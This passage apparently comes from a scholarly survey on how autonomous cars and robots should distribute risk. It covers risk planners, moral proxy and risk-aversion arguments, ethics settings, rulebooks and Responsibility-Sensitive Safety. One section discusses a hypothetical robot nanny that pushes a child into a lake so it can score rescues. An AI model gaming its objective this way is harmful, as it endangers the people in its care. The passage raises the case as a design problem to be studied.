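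Geisslinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted about two months after the criticism appeared, includes an experiment that derives the weights from people's preferences between the principles. This gives the weights a better basis than making them equal. But a survey about how to balance four principles cannot show that they are the right four, or that respondents would accept what the formulas do in unusual cases.

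### Risk from each road user's perspective

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticize Geisslinger's planner for estimating every risk from the car's perspective. They argue that risk differs between two road users because a collision may hurt one more than the other, and because one may be less certain about what the other will do. For example, a driver may be unable to see a car in her blind spot while that car's sensors follow her closely.

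For each pair, their planner calculates one risk from the car's perspective and another from the other road user's. It can then minimise one of three costs. The "egoistic" cost averages the risks from the car's perspective, the "altruistic" cost averages those from the others' perspectives, and the "collective" cost is the mean of the two:

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The planner also tries to keep the car close to its intended route and speed. The car cannot observe how uncertain other people are about it, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They used 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging lanes and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. They simulated each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, once per level of uncertainty.

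Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent but raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The altruistic cost gave the worst overall results, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective cost did.

Considering other people slowed the car down in some settings but not in others. In one merging scenario, the car entered a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low, but dropped back to a larger gap when it was moderate or high. Across the merging scenarios with low uncertainty, the car travelled slightly further on average with the collective cost than with the egoistic one (94.2 metres against 92.6). At the T-junctions, it travelled slightly less far (51.7 metres against 52.3).

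These percentages describe the planner's own risk scores, not how many fewer people would be injured. The other vehicles did not react to the car, although a driver who is unsure about a car may well brake. Every other road user in a scenario had the same level of uncertainty, whereas in real traffic one driver may be watching the car while another looks at a phone. The software measured severity by kinetic energy and used only part of the difference in perspective on speed. Tolksdorf and colleagues expect a better severity model to show larger differences between road users.

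Another assumption, which matters more for pedestrians, is that each person's best guess about the car's path is the path it has actually planned, with some uncertainty around that guess. The model therefore can't represent someone who is confidently wrong. A pedestrian who is sure that the car will stop when it plans to drive on is in serious danger, but the planner would make the car more assertive because she is certain. People who have learned that robots always give way are especially likely to wrongly expect the car to stop.

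The collective cost is still the total of the car's risks and everyone else's, divided by a number that is the same for every plan, so a planner that minimises it would choose the plan that puts a 0.3 per cent risk on the patient. Tolksdorf and colleagues improve the estimates that go into the total, but they do not address how unevenly the risk falls. A planner could combine their estimates with an equality term or a limit on each person's risk.

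### Who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk

Two people can face the same risk from a robot but have different grounds for objecting to it. A patient whose medicine the robot is carrying benefits from the trip, while a visitor in the same corridor may not. Both may have had no say in how close the robot can come.

Douglas and colleagues use three roles to describe such differences: those who make decisions about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. For a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, the physical risks divide roughly as follows:

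| | Decides | Benefits | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that develops and runs it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passenger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrian nearby | No | No | Yes |
| Regulator | Yes | No | No |

Passengers and pedestrians both depend on the company's decisions. Douglas and colleagues draw on one strand of political theory, which defines domination as arbitrary power over others, meaning power that isn't limited by effective and publicly known rules. They argue that the company does not dominate its passengers, because they chose to ride and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians made no such choice, and they cannot keep the cars off their streets except by campaigning for a ban. Beyond the limits set by traffic law, the company's decisions about pedestrians' risk are arbitrary, which can wrong them even if no car ever hits them.

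According to Douglas and colleagues, the company's obligations to reduce risk and to account for its decisions can stop this dependence from becoming domination. But these obligations work only if somebody can enforce them. A company might adopt Geisslinger's planner with a large weight on equality, then lower the weight in a software update without pedestrians knowing. A regulator could prevent this by requiring companies to publish the weights and seek approval before changing them.

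Researchers agree less about who should choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus among all road users but also say it is important for individual users to have a choice. De Melo and colleagues recommend giving owners some control, within limits set by governments and manufacturers, so that more people will adopt the cars. An owner's setting would affect pedestrians who had no part in choosing it, and in de Melo's experiments people were less willing to protect pedestrians when their own risk was higher.

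In a later book, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public has to decide whom driverless cars should save. A public decision would at least give pedestrians a say. But a majority could choose weights that leave a small minority, such as wheelchair users, with more risk than anyone else, unless a rule forbids some trade-offs.

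## Whose attitude to risk the robot should have

A self-driving car's owner, its manufacturer and a regulator may each accept a different chance of a collision, and the software has to follow somebody's attitude to risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) treats such a car as a moral proxy, an artificial agent that decides on behalf of a person or group. It may act for an individual, such as the owner or the driver it replaces, or for someone who controls many machines at once, such as a manufacturer or a regulator. Thoma calls the difficulty of choosing between these two roles the moral proxy problem.

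### Four premises

Thoma argues as follows:

1. Designers normally give a robot an objective, a number that measures how well things have gone, and program or train it to maximise the expected value of that number. This makes the robot neutral about risk to the objective itself.
2. People may reasonably be more cautious than that, even after careful thought.
3. A robot that acts for an individual should follow the considered judgement of people in that position, so its software should allow for such caution.
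4. A designer or regulator settles thousands of cases at once, and over that many cases caution almost certainly gives a worse total. A robot that acts for them should therefore be neutral about risk in each case.

If all four premises are true, nobody can decide how cautious a robot should be without first deciding whom it acts for.

The first premise needs explaining because expected utility theory does allow one kind of caution. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a seminar talk on the same argument, Thoma gives the example of someone whose utility from money is the square root of the amount. A guaranteed £100 has a utility of 10. An even chance of £300 or nothing has an expected utility of 8.66, so this person takes the £100, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. She is cautious because each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before.

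This explanation does not work for lives, since few people think that the third person rescued matters less than the first. Thoma uses the term "pure" risk aversion for caution that remains when every unit of the good has the same value. Standard design, in which designers write down the costs directly and minimise the average, rules it out. Planners that minimise CVaR can still show it, as can those whose utilities come from comparisons between gambles.

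### Two cases, once and many times

In Thoma's first case, an automated rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected numbers of people saved are 1 and 1.5, so a risk-neutral centre chooses the second accident. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34 per cent. The expected number is then 1.02, still just enough for a risk-neutral centre to choose the second accident.

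In the second case, a driverless car approaches a person stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills both people in a car coming up from behind. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. A cautious driver might stay, to rule out killing two people.

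Thoma then imagines someone making a hundred rescue decisions or 100,000 lane decisions at once, choosing the same option each time, with every case independent of the others.

| | Cautious choice | Neutral choice | Chance that the neutral choice does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rescues | 100 saved | 150 saved on average | 0.04% |
| 100,000 lane decisions | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average | 0.01% |

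In the rescues, the risk-neutral choice does worse only if the team succeeds at 33 or fewer of the hundred accidents. The probability of this is 0.044 per cent, well below Thoma's limit of 0.5 per cent. For the lane decisions, she compares each policy with 250 deaths. She correctly puts the chance of more than 250 deaths from changing lanes at about 0.7 per cent. She puts the chance of fewer than 250 deaths from staying in lane at under 0.1 per cent, but the binomial distribution gives about 0.14 per cent. This error does not affect her argument, because the chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying is only about one in ten thousand.

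The number of repetitions matters more. In the 34 per cent version of the rescue case, a centre that always chose the second accident would have a 46 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100 people in a hundred rescues. The chance of saving fewer than one person per rescue on average would fall below 0.5 per cent only after about 33,500 rescues, and no regional rescue service will face that many choices of this kind. The fourth premise is therefore much more convincing for a large fleet of cars than for a single rescue centre with two nearly equal options.

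The lane case also supports the second premise less strongly than the rescue case does. Staying in lane exposes one person to a risk of 0.3 per cent, while changing lanes exposes two people to a risk of 0.1 per cent each. A driver who stays is cautious about the number of deaths, but a driver who wanted to limit the highest risk to any individual would change lanes.

### Samuelson's puzzle

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a similar contrast between one case and many. He had offered a colleague a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he was willing to take a hundred such bets. He would gain $5,000 on average from the series, and would lose money only if he won 33 or fewer of the tosses. The rescue case is the same bet with lives instead of money, because going to the second accident gives an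 even chance of saving two more people or one fewer than the option that saves one person for certain.

Samuelson proved that someone who maximises expected utility cannot refuse a single bet but accept a hundred of them if he would refuse the single bet however much he had already won or lost. After 99 tosses he would refuse the hundredth, so he must prefer 99 bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none. Samuelson's colleague could consistently give both answers if he would accept a single bet once he was richer. That attitude would not suit a rescue centre, because its team would take more risk with people's lives whenever teams elsewhere had already saved many others.

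Thoma points out that she is not accusing anyone of inconsistency, because the coordinator who prefers the safe rescue is deciding a single case, while the designer who prefers the risky policy is deciding for the whole series.

### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational choice that permits pure risk aversion. List the outcomes of an action from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. Let pₖ be the probability of doing at least as well as outcome *k*. The action's risk-weighted expected utility is

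REU(a) = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The action is sure to achieve at least the worst outcome, so u₁ counts in full. The function *r* sets how much weight each possible improvement gets, running from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. Each person has her own *r*, just as she has her own utilities. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person's curve lies below the line r(p) = p.

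One of many possible cautious curves is r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which gives a 50 per cent chance a weight of 0.29. Going to the second accident then scores 3 × 0.29 = 0.88, which is less than 1, so the team goes to the first. If each death has a utility of −1, staying in lane scores −0.055 and changing lanes scores −0.063, so the car stays. With another cautious curve, r(p) = p², the second accident scores 0.75 and the team still goes to the first, but staying in lane scores −0.006 and changing lanes −0.004, so the car changes lanes. The car stays in its lane only if the curve gives rare disasters a great deal of weight. The first curve weights a one-in-a-thousand crash as if its probability were over 3 per cent.

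When the designer applies the first curve to the total of a whole series, the neutral policy scores higher. A hundred risky rescues score about 139, compared with 100 for the safe ones. For 100,000 lane decisions, changing lanes scores about −214 and staying about −312. Samuelson's colleague could therefore give both his answers without violating Buchak's theory. But a designer who reconsidered each case separately would return to the cautious choice, a reversal like those CVaR can produce over several steps. To get the better total, the designer has to fix the policy in advance and keep to it.

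### When every car makes the same mistake

Thoma assumes that the cases are independent. But cars in a fleet run the same software, so one error in estimating the speed of approaching traffic could affect every lane change.

Suppose that the estimate of 0.1 per cent for a fatal crash is an average over two possibilities. With probability 0.8 the true danger is 0.05 per cent, and with probability 0.2 it is 0.3 per cent. In a single encounter this makes no difference, since the overall chance of a crash is still 0.1 per cent. Over 100,000 encounters, changing lanes would cause about 100 deaths if the danger is low and about 600 if it is high. The expected number is

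0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200

This is the same as before, except that the standard deviation rises from about 20 deaths to about 200. Staying in lane still causes about 300 deaths, but there is now a 20 per cent chance that changing lanes will cause about 600. More repetitions would average out luck, but over a million encounters there would still be a 20 per cent chance that changing lanes causes about 6,000 deaths instead of 3,000.

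A designer who looks only at expected deaths still makes the cars change lanes. One who uses the curve r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) scores changing lanes at about −324, ignoring the small random variation within each possibility, and keeps the cars in their lanes. With r(p) = p², the score is −280 and the cars change lanes. Shared errors therefore remove the near-certainty of a better total, which was Thoma's reason for saying that a designer should not be cautious, but they do not prove that a designer should be.

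Shared errors can even reverse her conclusion. Human drivers also misjudge speeds, but they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many drivers. When a manufacturer installs one estimate in every car, the errors don't cancel out in this way, so the manufacturer has a reason for caution that an individual driver does not.

Unlike an individual, the manufacturer can also learn from the whole fleet. After 10,000 lane changes, it should have seen about 5 fatal crashes if the danger is low and about 30 if it is high, a difference that is easy to detect. If the danger proves high and the cars then stay in their lanes for the remaining 90,000 encounters, total deaths in the bad case fall from about 600 to about 330. The expected number falls from 200 to about 146. In this example, a gradual release with a review is better than deciding all 100,000 cases at once, though about 60 people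 would die before the review in the bad case. Each software update could introduce a new shared error, so the manufacturer would have to repeat the process.

### How cautious people are on their own behalf

A robot that acts for an individual needs to know how cautious that individual is. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this with 82 people from a university, aged 21 to 32 and mostly engineers. Participants imagined shopping for a grocery delivery service during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could take a 5, 10 or 20-minute route to the milk, and the faster routes carried a greater risk that sick people would cough on them. In each of nine trials, participants saw the number of sick people, how ill they were and the chance of being coughed on, then chose their most and least preferred routes.

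The average choice was 0.6 on a scale from 0 (the slowest and safest route) to 1 (the fastest and riskiest). Individual averages ranged from 0 to 1, so at least one person always took the safest route and at least one always took the riskiest. Nobody minimised expected risk in all nine trials.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that prospect theory describes the choices better than CVaR or expected risk. The average mismatch was about 0.2 for prospect theory, 0.3 for CVaR and 0.4 for expected risk. But for each participant, they scored CVaR by the better of its own fit and that of expected risk, and prospect theory by the best of all three fits, so prospect theory could not have scored worse than the other two. The result shows that a more flexible model can cover more kinds of people, but it does not show that people weigh probabilities as prospect theory describes.

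The study gives better evidence about how to find out a person's attitude to risk. Participants' answers to a standard questionnaire, with items such as "I commonly make risky decisions", had almost no correlation with the routes they took. An owner who sets a robot to "cautious" because she sees herself that way may therefore get a robot that doesn't choose as she would. Suresh and colleagues suggest learning people's preferences from their behaviour instead. That might not be enough for a robot among people, because the participants put only themselves at risk, and the study does not show how much risk they would let a robot impose on somebody else.

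### Letting owners choose

Some philosophers and engineers would let each owner choose how a self-driving car behaves when lives are at stake. They call this a personal ethics setting, as opposed to a mandatory one imposed by the state. Thoma notes that if reasonable people also differ about risk, a personal setting should let the owner choose how cautious the car is. If the designer cannot find out what the user wants, the designer could adopt the most cautious of the reasonable attitudes to risk, a principle Buchak has defended for choices on behalf of others.

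One argument for personal settings is that they match control with responsibility. It seems unfair to hold an owner responsible for a choice that she could not influence and would not have made. Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020), in *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, argue that letting users choose makes it more likely that someone can be held responsible for harm. A second argument is that manufacturers and governments should stay neutral on moral questions about which reasonable people disagree, and let individuals decide.

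A third argument is that a mandatory setting would be paternalistic, a worry the German ethics commission also raised in 2017. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was rightfully hers, which is the point in dispute. In the lane case, none of the people in danger chose the owner's setting. A personal setting is much easier to defend when the risk falls on the person who sets it, as when a patient decides how fast her robotic wheelchair may go on an empty path.

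Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller object that owners would choose selfishly and make everyone less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each owner has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of riding in a car that must either sacrifice its one passenger or hit five other people. Those five are also owners, so each owner has a 5 in 10,000 chance each year of being among them. The table gives each owner's yearly chance of dying in such an accident, per 10,000.

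| | Other cars minimise deaths | Other cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises deaths | 1 | 6 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 5 |

An owner is safer if her car protects her, whatever the other owners do. If every owner reasons this way, each faces a risk of 5 instead of 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bracanović recounts in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expect even owners who start with the unselfish setting to switch once they notice others taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller want governments to require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

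The evidence on whether owners would be so selfish is mixed. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants would have sacrificed even a child to save themselves. But *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) reports a representative German survey about ordinary traffic in which people were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Most of de Melo's participants also chose to swerve away from pedestrians at risk to themselves. People may be less selfish about small risks than about certain death, and a car will face small risks far more often.

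Gogoll and Müller's objection does not settle how cautious a car should be about the total number of deaths. In Thoma's lane case, the owner is safe either way, so she gains nothing from a selfish setting, and her choice does not change the odds for anyone else's car. A mandatory setting would need a different defence, such as the lives it would save, about a hundred over 100,000 cases. Thoma thinks both personal and mandatory settings have serious drawbacks. Designers who allowed personal settings would knowingly produce fleets that kill more people, while mandatory settings would give governments or companies control over decisions that individuals used to make. Owners would then have to live with the results of choices they would not have made.

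She also argues that owners and manufacturers cannot simply share responsibility. Before they can negotiate the setting, somebody has to decide whether to look at one case or at thousands. A manufacturer that had followed each owner's wishes could fairly object to taking the blame for the combined outcome.

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting and wants cars to have no rules for choosing one life over another. He argues that a mandatory setting would override people's moral autonomy and use some of them merely as a means of saving others. It might also spread fear, as a hospital would if it killed healthy visitors for their organs. Cars could do without such rules in rare dilemmas where somebody is certain to die, but not in the lane case, because the car puts somebody at risk whichever lane it takes. Krügel and Uhl make the same point about ordinary traffic, where even a simple rule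 such as "hit the brakes" distributes risk between road users.

### May people leave such decisions to machines?

Thoma assumes that a machine may make these choices for someone. The philosopher Linda Eggert asks whether people may leave decisions about harming others to machines at all, in driverless cars or autonomous weapons. She gives several reasons against it that hold even if the machines cause less harm, though she does not conclude that it is never permissible.

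One of Eggert's reasons concerns what she calls moral receptiveness. A responsible person can recognise the moral features of a situation, reason about them, and want to get the decision right. Eggert holds that current machines lack these capacities, and that programming a machine to act as if it respected people's rights does not provide them. She compares leaving moral decisions to such machines with appointing a psychopath as a judge. People could object that the judge did not care about justice, even if the verdicts were right.

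This comparison suits a criminal trial better than a lane change. A human driver has perhaps a second to react and cannot think through everyone's rights, but a designer has months and can consult the public and test the result. On this view, receptive people make the moral decision in advance and the car carries it out. Eggert anticipates part of this reply, objecting that some systems act so independently of their designers that nobody can trace a particular harm to a human decision. Her objection is therefore weaker for a car that follows a published rule about lane changes than for one whose manoeuvres even its engineers cannot explain.

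Eggert also doubts that a machine has all the permissions of the person it acts for. Someone who could save five strangers only by dying is usually allowed to refuse. But a government has to treat every citizen's life as equally valuable, so it may have to forbid cars from favouring their passengers. If Eggert is right, owners cannot justify a selfish setting by saying they would have been allowed to make the same choice while driving. Her argument is a weaker objection to letting owners choose how cautious the car is, since that choice need not favour anyone.

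Another difficulty is that a machine has no duties in the usual sense. If violating a right means breaching a duty, it is unclear whether someone injured by a self-driving car has been wronged or has merely had bad luck, like someone struck by lightning. Eggert rejects the comparison with lightning because the injured person should have a claim to compensation. She points out that compensation does not require anyone to be at fault, and that the people who benefit from the cars could pay it, for instance. Punishment does require fault, so a society that relies on machines may have fewer people to punish for the deaths that still occur.

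That loss has to be weighed against the number of deaths. If machines would kill 200 people where human drivers would kill 300, keeping the human drivers means accepting 100 more deaths so that there is somebody to blame. Eggert herself says that preferring more harm just for clearer grounds for redress would be a kind of fetishism. But she adds that the 200 would include some people who would have been safe among human drivers. Their families could still ask who had decided that these deaths were acceptable.

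## Building rules and norms into the choice

Eggert's grieving families would want to know how a death came about, which a count of deaths does not show. Promises, permissions, blame and right of way also depend on how an outcome comes about. Suppose the hospital robot goes first at a narrow crossing and a patient waits eight seconds. She has little to complain about if the robot had right of way, but more if it had flashed a light to let her go and then went anyway. If the delay and danger are the same in both cases, a planner that scores only outcomes treats them alike.

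### A robot that pushes a child into a lake

Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that maximises its total utility over time. A child in the water has a utility of −0.2 and a rescued child 0.5. If the robot is confident that it can rescue the child, it gains 0.3 each time it pushes her in and pulls her out, and nothing if it leaves her alone.

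Yun and colleagues try to prevent this by scoring whole sequences of states. They list nine properties such a score might have and test three ways of calculating it. The first averages the utility. The second, which they call "blame", counts only bad states and ignores the starting state because the robot did not cause it. The third is similar but gives a repeated bad state less weight each time.

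| What happens | Average | Blame | Blame, less for repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child is in the water, robot rescues her | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, then robot pushes her in and rescues her again | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

The average does not penalise the push. Both blame scores do, but they give no credit for a rescue, since a child scores 0 both in the water and on dry land. None of the three has all nine properties. Yun and colleagues offer no general proof that no formula can, but two of the properties conflict. One requires a sequence with a single state to score zero, and the other requires it to score that state's utility. A designer can drop one of those two without much loss. It is harder to decide whether to keep the property that nothing added later may raise a score. This property stops the robot from offsetting a push with later good actions, but it also means that a robot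 that has knocked somebody over cannot improve its score by fetching a nurse.

A designer could instead include the history in the description of the state and give "in the water because the robot pushed her" a very high penalty. That would stop the nanny from pushing her. But a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, as it can with the penalty for ignoring a patient's refusal. The robot would also break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow, and many people think a promise is supposed to rule out this kind of calculation.

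### What norms are for

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, gives a practical reason for robots to follow norms. He starts from the need for trust, whereas people usually treat morality as the foundation of good behaviour and trust as its result. A society gains resources when its members cooperate, but cooperation requires trust, and trusting someone means being vulnerable to them. Norms discourage people from exploiting that vulnerability. If everybody could drive on either side of the road, they would all have to drive slowly and would still crash often. A norm of driving on the right saves everyone time without negotiation.

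The light at the crossing works in the same way. With the costs in the crossing game, a patient should trust the light as long as the robot acts against its signal in fewer than 8 per cent of encounters. A planner that scores each encounter separately will make the robot act against its signal whenever the robot is in a hurry and the patient has not yet moved, because this saves a few seconds. Once this happens in more than 8 per cent of encounters, patients do better to ignore the light, and both the patient and the robot wait, at a cost of 10 each.

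Kuipers accepts that a utility function could in principle include such effects, but he argues that in practice designers give each agent its own expected reward to maximise, which tends to destroy trust. He doesn't think rules are enough either. They are fast and easy to explain, but they always have exceptions, and moral situations are too varied for a short list to cover. He proposes combining quick responses to familiar patterns, slower analysis of past decisions, and learning over a longer period. This is a good argument for giving robots norms, but it leaves open which of several engineering methods a planner should use to combine them with costs.

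### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes every action that breaks a rule before the planner compares costs:

minimise EC(a), subject to gᵢ(a) ≤ 0 for every rule *i*

Here gᵢ measures how far an action exceeds the limit set by rule *i*. If the robot has told a patient to go first, no amount of time saved can make up for breaking that promise.

Rules treated as hard constraints can conflict. Suppose a robot must stay a metre away from patients and must never block a fire door. If a patient walks towards it and the only free floor is in front of the door, no action satisfies both rules, so the optimiser has no solution to return. The software then needs a fallback, such as stopping the robot, which breaks one of the rules, so whoever wrote the fallback has implicitly ranked them. The optimiser fails in this way whenever every option breaks some rule, even if one breach is trivial and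 another is grave, because hard constraints do not distinguish between them.

Uncertainty causes a similar problem. If the one-metre rule must hold with probability 1, the robot can't pass anybody, because any patient might lurch sideways. A chance constraint lowers the required probability to, say, 0.999. With 200 encounters a day, that allows about 73 violations a year. This might be acceptable for coming too close but not for knocking people down, so the required probability has to be chosen separately for each rule.

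### Ranked rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that always gives an answer, developed for nuTonomy's driverless cars. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is 0 if the outcome complies and higher the worse the breach. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess speed. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

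In one of their examples, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked | Leaves lane | Too close to vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: cross the line by more | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Don't get blocked" has the highest priority, and a fourth rule, which prefers shorter paths, has the lowest. The paths get longer from A to D. If keeping in lane ranks above keeping clear of the vehicle, the order from best to worst is B, C, D, A. If keeping clear ranks above keeping in lane, it is C, D, B, A. The designer may also leave those two rules unranked. Then C still ranks above D, and A still ranks last, but B is not comparable with C or D, and the manufacturer may choose between them.

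When ranked rules conflict, the designer can therefore tell from the list which one takes priority. If every option breaks a rule, the car takes the least bad option. Censi and colleagues deliberately leave out the concept of an infeasible problem, because a moving car has to do something even if all its options are terrible.

The planner may still make a poor choice. In one test, the researchers made it behave as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 metre a second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and so hit at a lower speed. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's fault above those that would be somebody else's, the car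 stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed, about 4 metres a second if it braked as hard as the test allowed. A company might prefer this ranking for legal reasons, although people in the other vehicles might object to it.

Uncertain facts are harder for a rulebook to handle than conflicting rules. Censi and colleagues rank outcomes, but a robot has to choose between actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Ranking outcomes works well because many of them don't violate the top rules at all, so they tie and lower rules can decide. If the planner compares expected violations, almost nothing ties, as with the car that put human risk strictly before a dog's life. Passing a patient is always slightly riskier than waiting, so the robot waits for ever. A designer can again ignore risks below some limit, but then a rulebook needs the same kind of figures as a chance constraint.

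### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, aim for a car that never causes an accident. No car can guarantee that it will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take right of way unless others give it, be careful where you can't see, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

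The rule against hitting someone from behind requires a minimum following distance:

d = max { 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B) }

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst behaviour that the rear car must reasonably allow for. The front car brakes at its hardest, B, while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*.

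Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with invented values of 0.5 seconds for ρ, 2 metres per second squared for *a*, 5 for *b* and 8 for B. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and 44.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is 10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.35 metres.

The required gap depends on these values. If the front car might brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the gap has to grow to about 34 metres. If it might stop instantly, the gap has to be about 54 metres, and heavy traffic could hardly move. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because choosing them means deciding what road users may assume about each other. Under the model, a driver who brakes harder than B has broken the rules, and responsibility for a resulting crash shifts to her, even if she braked to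 avoid hitting a child.

RSS is designed so that a car's duties don't conflict. The car works out the proper response to each other vehicle separately, as a limit on its acceleration, and then obeys the strictest limit. To keep these limits compatible, the model does not require a driver to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because that could contradict a duty to brake for the car in front. When someone else's bad driving threatens to cause a crash, the car is required to take evasive action only when this doesn't breach its duties to others. Censi and colleagues regard their fault-first ranking as an example of the same principle, so the objection that the blameless collision may be the more violent one also applies to RSS.

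These restrictions make it possible to prove that if all cars on a road with parallel lanes respond properly, no two of them collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the part about driving in line, checked with a theorem prover. Such a proof holds with probability 1, but only under its assumptions about braking, response times and what the sensors detect. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as a way of breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check, and treats the full proof of a car's safety as a goal not yet reached. For sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead set a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers.

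The model fits pedestrians less well. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, a pedestrian standing in a residential street needs 50 centimetres of space. For one running at 10 kilometres an hour, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give roughly 15 metres, but the calculation that produces the 50 centimetres gives only about 5 metres here. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may drive past at normal speed. It must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible if she steps out later. That rule seems fair for an attentive adult, but it also applies to a four-year-old at the kerb unless somebody sets separate values for children.

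*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in the logic of obligations and permissions, as a duty to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. It also points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. The mathematics can show that a car stays on the right side of that line, but it can't determine where the line should be.

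### How rule-based planners perform

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, built a rulebook into a planner that chooses a new path ten times a second. They put nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency. To make planning faster, they gave up strict ranking, so a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a small breach in a higher one. The planner may break most rules by some amount, called a "slack". Its penalty for doing so is the sum of the squared slacks, weighted by 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 from the top tier to the bottom. Over any one time step, exceeding the speed limit by 1 metre a second therefore adds as much to the penalty as going about 3 centimetres beyond the safety margin at the road's edge.

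Hajieghrary and colleagues tested their planner in simulation on 150 busy scenes from Waymo's traffic recordings and compared it with the human driver's recorded path. On 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner complied 93.6 per cent of the time and the human path 93.7 per cent. Two other planners reached 91.8 and 91.5 per cent. Ranking the four tiers of rules improved compliance. When all four tiers had the same weight, the planner fell 0.91 points behind the human path, compared with 0.04 points when they were ranked. Making all the weights equally large did no better.

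The planner did worse on some rules than the average suggests. It stayed within the speed limit 97.3 per cent of the time (99.5 for the human path) and on the drivable surface 97.9 per cent (100 for the human path). It yielded at pedestrian crossings about as well as the human driver, although it has no rule about crossings. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute such results partly to other rules that happen to have the same effect, and partly to their scoring method, which counts moments when a rule does not apply as compliance. They wrote the scoring rules themselves, and the simulated car always knew exactly where everyone was.

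Standard benchmarks measure rule-following only roughly. According to *Mosaic* (2026), the widely used nuPlan benchmark treats serious safety violations like breaches of a hard constraint, reducing a scenario's score to zero, while speeding only lowers a weighted average. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) argues that simulators made from recorded drives mostly leave out signs and road markings, so they can't test whether a planner obeys them. It proposes scenarios that test individual rules, with an automatic check for each rule.

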